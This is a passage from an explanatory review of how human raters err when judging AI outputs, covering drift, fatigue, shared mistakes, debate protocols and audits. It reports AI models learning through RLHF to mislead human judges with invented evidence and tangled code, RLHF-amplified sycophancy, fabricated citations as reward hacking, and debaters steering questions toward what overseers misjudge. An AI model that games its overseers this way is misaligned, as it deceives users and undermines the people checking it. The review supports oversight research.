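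*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, used hidden repeats in this way. One annotator gave the same label on 61 of 80 repeats and the other on 67 of 80. The first annotator showed no sign of a moving standard, changing three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else. The second annotator's share of "annoying" labels on recent papers jumped from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days, but was flat within each batch. Because the items appeared in random order, such a jump affects comparisons between groups of papers much less than it affects the overall rate. An adaptive search doesn't have that protection, since the replies shown late in the search differ from those shown early.

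Repeating a question is less useful if raters remember their earlier answers. *Aligning to Illusions* gives some reason to think that they often don't remember. In this 2026 experiment, 50 people chose between AI responses, and in 200 trials the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen response for the rejected one. Some participants then justified the response they had rejected. Others didn't report the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they seem to have remembered something about that choice.

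Most preference datasets don't allow this kind of check. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that in widely used RLHF datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. In PRISM, where this sometimes happens, they found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by 15 to 90 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. There is no plausible reason to prefer any of these scores, so it looks more like the person had no standard than that their standard changed.

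### Evidence of moving standards

The best evidence of drift in judgments of AI outputs comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and choose one, declare a tie or say that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%.

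The increase came from both existing and new voters. Among voters active for at least a month, the increase for the same voter was 1.90 points a month, and 2.30 points when that voter judged the same pair of models again. People who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Controls for language, topic and difficulty made little difference. But the data contain no prompt texts, so voters may have asked harder questions in ways that the controls missed. Chen and colleagues also identify voters only by network address. They can't tell whether people raised their standards or noticed more flaws.

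Comparisons were much more stable. In 2024, when people cast most of the votes, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. That share had fallen by up to nine points in the first months of the data, when people cast few votes on a small set of models. This kind of drift is therefore a bigger problem when searching for a threshold of acceptability than when training a reward model on comparisons.

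The size of the drift gives a rough idea of how long answers stay useful. An increase of 1.71 percentage points from 17.1% raises the log-odds by about 0.12. If the logistic rater became stricter at that rate, the threshold would move about 12 places a month. If a project collects 400 answers a month, its estimate of the threshold has a standard error of at least ten places after one month. The average answer is by then two weeks old, so it is about six places out of date. By this calculation, the best estimate uses only about the last five weeks of answers.

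A project can also measure the drift and correct for it. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly changes from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted them from the votes on its pairs. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A labelling project could measure drift by mixing in a fixed set of reference replies throughout.

### Evidence of fatigue and inconsistency

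The clearest recent decline in agreement appears in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), in which three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their chance-corrected agreement score fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, which is equivalent to raw agreement between two annotators falling from about 94% to 68%. Runs of identical labels also grew longer, which may mean that the students were paying less attention. Neither labelling speed nor tweet length explained the decline.

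The best predictor of agreement on a tweet was the time between its first and last labels. The agreement score was 0.98 when all three students labelled the tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when the gap was more than a day. This could mean that standards drift from day to day, but later batches also had longer gaps, so the data don't clearly separate the effect of the gap from fatigue. The students who labelled a tweet within a minute of each other might also have been talking, although the software didn't show them each other's labels.

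Studies of AI outputs differ on how consistently people repeat their judgments. In the repeated comparisons from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same response 68% of the time overall. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), every repeated rating of a pair of responses was within one point of the original on a five-point scale, even after a long delay and with the responses in reverse order. It is easier to come within one point of an earlier rating than to prefer the same response again, so the two results differ less than they appear to.

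There is less direct evidence of fatigue. Four of the seven people who judged AI-written stories for *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reported no fatigue, and their pace was stable. Of the other three, one thought fatigue would have changed their judgments and two answered "maybe". But people may not notice their own lapses, so repeating some items without telling the raters would give better evidence than a survey.

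Raters' accuracy may depend as much on the mix of questions as on their number. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* warns that auditors who see almost entirely harmless AI actions may struggle to stay attentive enough to catch the rare failure. A threshold search has the opposite problem, since it soon shows the rater mostly close calls.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that the content raters read could also change them. It predicts that the longer people read distressing material, the more they will prefer responses that offer unconditional validation. The paper proposes a test of this but reports no measurements. If the prediction is right, fatigue would push the reward model towards validating responses as well as adding random errors.

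### Evidence of order effects

Most measured effects of the preceding question are small. Chen and colleagues found that seeing a stronger model in one comparison did not make voters harsher in the next. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019), which studied algorithms that choose survey questions adaptively, measured order effects in a Facebook survey with randomly ordered questions. A question's position and the question before it usually had effects of less than 0.2 standard deviations. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found no sign of lasting anchoring when people checked figures that an AI had extracted from tables. The AI's accuracy on the first three screens had no effect on how they handled the next seven.

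There are exceptions. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective texts, consistent with a contrast effect. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which annotators answered questions about hate speech and offensive language in tweets. They labelled 40.0% of tweets as offensive when both questions were on one screen, but 33.8% when they answered them one after the other in one of the two possible orders. People who ranked AI responses for *PRISM-X* (2026) slightly favoured those further to the right on the screen. Projects can balance out this bias by shuffling the positions.

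Such effects average out under random order but may not under adaptive order. A bias of 0.2 standard deviations does little harm if it is as likely to raise a score as to lower it. But if the algorithm usually approaches the threshold from the same side, the bias usually has the same direction, and collecting more answers doesn't remove it.

Raters may also form their standard from the outputs they see, which *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls criteria drift. In that study, people grading a language model's outputs changed their criteria in response to those outputs. Two searches that start from different replies could therefore end at different thresholds, even if the rater makes no mistakes in either.

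## Mistakes that repeat and that question selection can seek out

A rater who believes a common myth about a medicine will probably make the same mistake every time the question comes up. Theorists call an error persistent if repeating the question produces the same error again. If a rater with p = 0.25 rejects reply 512 seven times but is only repeating the first answer, the odds that the reply is unacceptable are still three to one, rather than the 2,187 to one that seven independent rejections would give.

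As noted earlier, such errors do little harm when they are isolated and far more when related questions fail together.

### Scattered persistent errors

Suppose the rater has one fixed verdict on each of the 1,024 medical replies, and a random quarter of these verdicts are wrong. Instead of repeating a question, the questioner can ask about neighbouring replies, then choose the threshold that contradicts the fewest verdicts. A threshold 20 places too high fits at least as well as the true one only if at least half of the 20 verdicts between them are wrong, and the probability of that is 1.4%. The chance that any threshold 20 or more places away, in either direction, fits at least as well is under 4%. The exact position is harder to find, because the true threshold has only about a 44% chance of fitting at least as well as every other.

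Braverman and Mossel (2007) proved in *Noisy sorting without resampling* that rankings survive persistent errors in much the same way. In their model, each pair of items has one fixed answer, which is right with probability at least ½ + γ, and errors on different pairs are independent. Their examples are sports results, which nobody can resample, and panels where a single expert compares each pair. Braverman and Mossel look for the order that contradicts the fewest answers.

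No method can reliably recover the exact order. Two neighbours in the true ranking should win and lose against the same other items, so only their direct comparison can distinguish them. Larger misplacements are easier to detect. Moving an item k places from its true position reverses k comparisons, and the wrong order fits the answers at least as well as the true order only if half or more of those k answers are wrong. With an error rate of p = 0.25, the probability of this is 8% for 10 places, 1.4% for 20 and 0.06% for 40.

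For n items, the largest displacement is therefore of order log n, with high probability. The total displacement is at most a constant times n, so the average does not grow with the length of the list. About n log n comparisons are enough, the same rate as when repeating a comparison gives an independent error each time.

But Braverman and Mossel's algorithm was not practical. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) report in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* that the upper bound on its running time is n to the power 3 + 110,525/(1 − 2p)⁴, an exponent of about 1.8 million for p = 0.25. Their own method, RiffleSort, takes on the order of n log n steps. It inserts items in batches into a nearly sorted list, using a search that lands close to the right place despite the errors, and then repairs the order locally. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee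 displacements of a smaller order. RiffleSort requires p to be below 1/4 if all pairs are equally hard, and below 1/11 if some can be much easier than others. People's error rates on near-ties exceed both limits, though a wrong order matters least there.

Braverman and Mossel add that errors need not be independent. Their proofs still work if each answer has a probability of at least ½ + γ of being right *given all the other answers*. This condition allows scattered errors but not systematic ones. A rater who has wrongly rejected replies 290 to 295 because they use unfamiliar drug names will probably reject 296 for the same reason, so given the other answers, the answer on 296 is more likely to be wrong than right.

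### A band of shared mistakes

Suppose replies fall into 1,000 quality levels, from worst to best, and those at level 601 or above are acceptable. Raters judge every level correctly except 601 to 610, which every rater rejects because replies at these levels happen to sound blunt. A question about a randomly chosen level gets a wrong answer 1% of the time.

Binary search queries levels 500, 750, 625, 563, 594, 610, 618, 614, 612 and 611. Only the answer about level 610 is wrong, but the search ends at 611, ten levels too high. A different sequence of questions would end there too, because any search has to find where the answers change from "unacceptable" to "acceptable", which is at the far end of the band. If the ten misjudged levels were scattered at random, a ten-question search would query one of them only about 10% of the time, and questions about neighbouring levels would reveal the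 error.

A noisy search does no better. Suppose raters also make random errors with probability 0.1, so that they reject levels in the band 90% of the time. Probabilistic bisection converges on level 611, after which about half of its questions are about 610 and half about 611. Each rejection of a level in the band multiplies the odds of 611 over 601 by nine, so five more rejections than acceptances turn even odds into 59,049 to one. About half of the answers are now wrong, compared with 11% for random questions, but they fit 611 as well as they would if it were the true threshold.

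Hiring more raters doesn't help when they all make the same mistake, because a larger majority only makes the wrong verdict look more secure. Even partly shared mistakes limit how much extra raters help. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average verdict of a thousand raters is about as precise as that of five independent ones.

The damage so far is small because the threshold is wrong for only 1% of levels. It grows if more replies fall in the band. Suppose the band is instead at 591 to 600, where raters accept replies that are slightly too poor, and a developer rewards a system for writing the lowest-level reply that raters accept. The system would learn to write at level 591, and raters would misjudge all of its replies, compared with 1% of ordinary replies.

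### The questions people normally get and the questions a system sends them

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, makes this point about debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems on tasks too complex for people to judge directly. One system, Alice, defends a statement, and another, Bob, attacks it. They narrow their dispute to a question small enough for a person to answer. Irving's argument has five steps:

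1. A very large computation that consults people at many points would give a safe answer if people made no mistakes, or perhaps only random ones.
2. Nobody can afford to run the whole computation, so the debaters pick out a small part of it and people answer only the questions there.
3. People make systematic mistakes, in unknown places. Assume they are wrong on at most a share ε of the questions in some distribution μ.
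4. A natural choice for μ is the questions people normally receive. Trained debaters, however, send people a different mixture, the *induced* distribution.
5. Most of the induced distribution may lie inside the share ε that people get wrong.

A debate can be unsafe even when people judge normal questions accurately. Suppose there are a million normal questions, people misjudge 1% of them, and a debate puts 20 questions to a judge. If the 20 were chosen at random, the chance that the judge would get them all wrong would be 10⁻⁴⁰. If the debaters choose them, the accuracy assumption allows all 20 to come from the 10,000 misjudged questions. The assumption limits how many questions people misjudge, but unlike a corruption budget, it doesn't limit how many answers are wrong, because a debater can use the misjudged questions repeatedly.

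A guarantee carries over if the two distributions are similar. If no question is more than c times as common in the induced distribution as in the natural one, the error rate under the induced distribution is at most cε. In the example with 1,000 levels, the search asks about level 610 half the time, while a random sample includes it once in 1,000 questions. So c is at least 500, and with ε = 1% the bound is useless because it exceeds 100%.

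*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is an attempt to set out what a developer would have to show. It assumes that human input is reliable enough "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries", which is the right distribution to consider. Tests on ordinary questions would not establish this reliability. Irving's fifth step is only a possibility, though, and how often it happens depends on what training teaches the debaters.

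### Letting an opponent overwrite some answers

Irving proposes a rule under which Alice can win only with arguments that survive such mistakes. Bob may reject questions that make up at most a share ε of μ, and whenever a person is asked one of them during the debate, Bob can replace the answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument is robust to errors on an ε-share of questions.

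With 1,000 levels and ε = 1%, Bob can overwrite the answers for ten levels. Suppose people again reject levels 601 to 610 by mistake. Alice can still prove that level 621 is acceptable, because people accept levels 611 to 621, and if 621 were unacceptable, all eleven answers would be wrong, more than the ten Bob can overwrite. She can prove in the same way that level 600 is unacceptable, but she can't prove either verdict for levels 601 to 620. Instead of confidently giving the wrong answer, 611, she now gives a range from 601 to 621, which contains the right answer, 601. If the designers had set ε to 0.5%, the range would be 606 to 616, which doesn't contain 601.

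A complete list of rejected questions would be too large to write down. Irving suggests taking a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, once the debaters know the topic. Cliff decides whether to reject each question and returns to the same state afterwards, so later questions can't influence earlier decisions. To check that Cliff doesn't reject too much, the organisers draw random questions from μ and count the rejections, which requires no human judgments. But Cliff has to work out a whole strategy in advance, which Irving says could be very hard. He is also unsure what the rule guarantees for debaters with limited computing power.

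In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how to measure ε by experiment when many of the questions people would have to answer have no known correct answer. Irving replied that in some cases larger teams with more expertise and time can give more accurate answers, which provides some information about ε if μ is known. Otherwise, he suggested, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little, though he called this option not amazing. It measures how much error the work can tolerate, but people may make more errors than that.

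Dai also doubted that useful arguments would survive. He imagined a debate about whether one computer program will ever stop running, with an oracle that can answer this question for any program. Questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could overwrite every relevant answer. Similarly, if questions about a rare drug make up 0.1% of μ and ε is 1%, Bob can overwrite every answer people give about the drug. Developers could define μ as questions about that drug alone, but they would then need evidence that people are accurate on that topic and on every other topic they treat separately. Irving did not address this objection in his reply.

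Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, called for a richer theory of human error. Tiredness mostly causes random mistakes, while manipulation can cause mistakes in a chosen direction, and a single ε does not distinguish these two kinds of mistake.

Later work clarifies which arguments are robust. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers a claim that is true if most of the relevant research papers support it. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers do, and the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be misreported. Each random check gives Bob a 26% chance of finding one, so about ten checks will probably expose her. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one misreported paper is enough to make it false, and Bob may have to check all 50. The paper's protocol lets Bob win by showing that an argument is this sensitive to error.

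Such a rule favours arguments with more evidence than they need, but it does not solve human error. Li and colleagues model human judgment as an oracle whose answers are correct by definition, so the protocol detects Alice's false claims but not the judge's mistakes. If people misjudge every paper that uses a certain statistical method, 17 errors could easily occur together.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for mistakes by the person. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, and each application has to supply both rates. If these are 10% and 5%, a false claim passes one check at most 15% of the time. It passes three checks at most about 0.3% of the time if the errors are independent, but up to 15% of the time if one misunderstanding affects all three.

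### Evidence that overseers share mistakes

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can check an AI system that is usually right. The 106 participants, all freelancers in the United Kingdom, each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They first gave a probability for each answer. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their probabilities. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes, they gave a final judgment. Half also received research suggestions written by GPT-4.

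GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants answered 74% correctly without its suggestions and 73% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. On average, they did no better than someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer.

More worryingly, on the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, participants' confidence in the wrong answer rose when they saw it and rose again after their own research. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as confirmation. Experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions for these questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Research still helped somewhat, because confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But if everyone defers to the same system, everyone is wrong on the same questions, and a vote among all 106 participants would not correct those errors.

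The participants were not experts, and the team tested only simple forms of assistance. An earlier experiment with 192 people and an older model had a similar outcome. That model alone was right 75% of the time, people who could question it were right 69% of the time, and people who also saw its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time.

In Recchia and colleagues' study, nobody had trained the model to mislead these judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of rewarding approval by training small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgments. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after this training.

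| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All judgments that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The figures for wrong outputs come from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the increase. People also spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs, so laziness can't explain it either. The reading model learned to invent more convincing evidence, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests people tried.

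In the first row, people ended up less accurate than a coin flip, which violates the assumption that every question has an error probability below one half. A majority vote then makes errors more likely, as in the earlier example with p = 0.6. If all wrong outputs were equally convincing and raters judged independently, a majority of five would accept 77% of the wrong outputs after training, compared with 65% for a single rater.

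Training can also turn a mild bias into a strong one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies responses to users who express a false belief. Suppose a model agrees with the user 20% of the time before training, and raters prefer agreement to correction in 62% of comparisons. In a Bradley–Terry model, this preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.5. If all agreeing responses have one reward and all corrections another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5β), where β measures how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model. The model then agrees 40% of the time with β = 2, 65% with β = 4 and 93% with β = 8. This analysis assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more would not reduce the effect.

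Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to questions and tested public reward models on them. On roughly 30–40% of these prompts, responses that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than those that corrected the mistake. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

Research written by AI systems may be especially prone to such errors. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that optimising research for human approval concentrates mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Suppose a set of results contains 100 obvious mistakes and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious mistakes but only 20% of the subtle ones. Of the 26 mistakes they miss, 16 are subtle, although subtle mistakes were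 only a sixth of the original total. Training on the reviewers' verdicts would increase the share of subtle mistakes further.

Bowkis and colleagues also warn against combining evidence that depends on the same assumption. If ten independent papers each multiply the odds that a system is safe by four, together they multiply the odds by about a million. Now suppose the papers share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, all ten would look favourable whether or not the system was safe. Together they can then multiply the odds by at most ten.

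### Modelling where raters are unreliable

If developers know where annotators go wrong, they can account for these errors in the model that learns from the answers. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how closely an annotator's feedback is expected to match their true preferences on a given question. In a test with unreliable annotators, the resulting preference models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did.

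Giving doubtful answers less weight slows a systematic error but does not reverse it. If a thousand raters all prefer the wrong reply, a model that treats them as slightly better than chance still learns the wrong preference. The model also needs to represent the direction of the error. Shapira and colleagues do this by subtracting a penalty from the reward of responses that agree with a false belief. In the simplified example above, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the bias exactly. This correction requires a detector that reliably recognises false beliefs and agreement with them, and training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues proved that their correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not test it.

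Datasets with known mistakes can show where raters fail. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides long solutions in which experts have confirmed the errors, so researchers can count how many an overseer misses. These counts apply to the kinds of error in the dataset, whereas Irving's ε is meant for mistakes whose location nobody knows.

A questioner can allow for unknown shared mistakes without correcting them. In the example with 1,000 levels, suppose thresholds of 601 and 611 are equally likely at first, and there is a 5% chance that raters misjudge the ten levels above the true threshold. If the threshold is 601 and raters make this mistake, their answers look the same as if the threshold were 611 and they made no shared mistake. The odds in favour of 611 therefore level off at about 19 to one, however many answers the questioner collects. That is much less misleading than 59,049 to one, and the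 questioner can see from the levelling off that more answers of the same kind are not worth collecting.

### Letting raters abstain

Raters who can answer "I don't know" don't have to guess on questions they recognise as too hard, but in the studies above many people were confident in wrong answers. In the reading task, training raised the share of wrong outputs that people accepted with 100% confidence. However, Wen and colleagues' payment scheme discouraged answers of 50%, so their study can't show how many people would have abstained if abstaining had cost them nothing.

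Abstention also leaves gaps exactly where an active algorithm asks its questions. An algorithm that ignores abstentions will keep selecting the same uncertain questions, and one that avoids those questions learns nothing about that part of the range. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether an oversight method can abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee bounded regret. Irving's rule in effect abstains without relying on raters to notice their mistakes. It left levels 601 to 620 undecided even though people were sure about all of them.

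### Auditing a random sample

Developers can also have better-informed people judge a random sample again, with more time and more sources. This is clearly useful for catching fabricated citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that only checking can distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that just looks sourced, and calls checking "the expensive step that preference pipelines skip".

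Audits can correct a systematic error even if no one knows its cause. Suppose raters approve 80% of 10,000 outputs. Experts then judge a random sample of 400 and overturn 40 approvals and no rejections. The estimated share of good outputs falls from 80% to 70%, with a margin of error of about three points. If an expert judgment costs $50 and an original label costs $1, the audit costs $20,000, twice as much as the original labels.

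The size of an audit's sample matters less than which questions the sample is drawn from. With the misjudged band at levels 601 to 610, an audit of 100 random levels has a 63% chance of including at least one misjudged level. Late in the search, half of the questions are about level 610, so an audit of five of them has a 97% chance of including that level. Irving notes that developers always know the induced distribution of questions, because they can observe it in the behaviour of the trained debaters. They can therefore sample from it directly, but have to resample after further training changes the questions.

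An audit's reliability depends on how well the auditors can judge the outputs. Wen and colleagues could detect the misleading outputs because they had better information than their raters, including an average of 34 tests per program, compared with the 2.4 that people wrote in a pilot study. They warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs may be fooled in the same way as raters. Bowkis and colleagues think that better training, interfaces and review procedures for human judges will probably not be enough for the hardest research questions. They suggest testing oversight methods on tasks that specialists can judge and other people can't, so that the specialists' verdicts can be treated as correct.

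Random audits also often miss rare failures. If 300 random audits find no mistake, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. A system that fails on one output in 100,000 would pass all 300 audits 99.7% of the time, even if it failed only where failure does the most damage.
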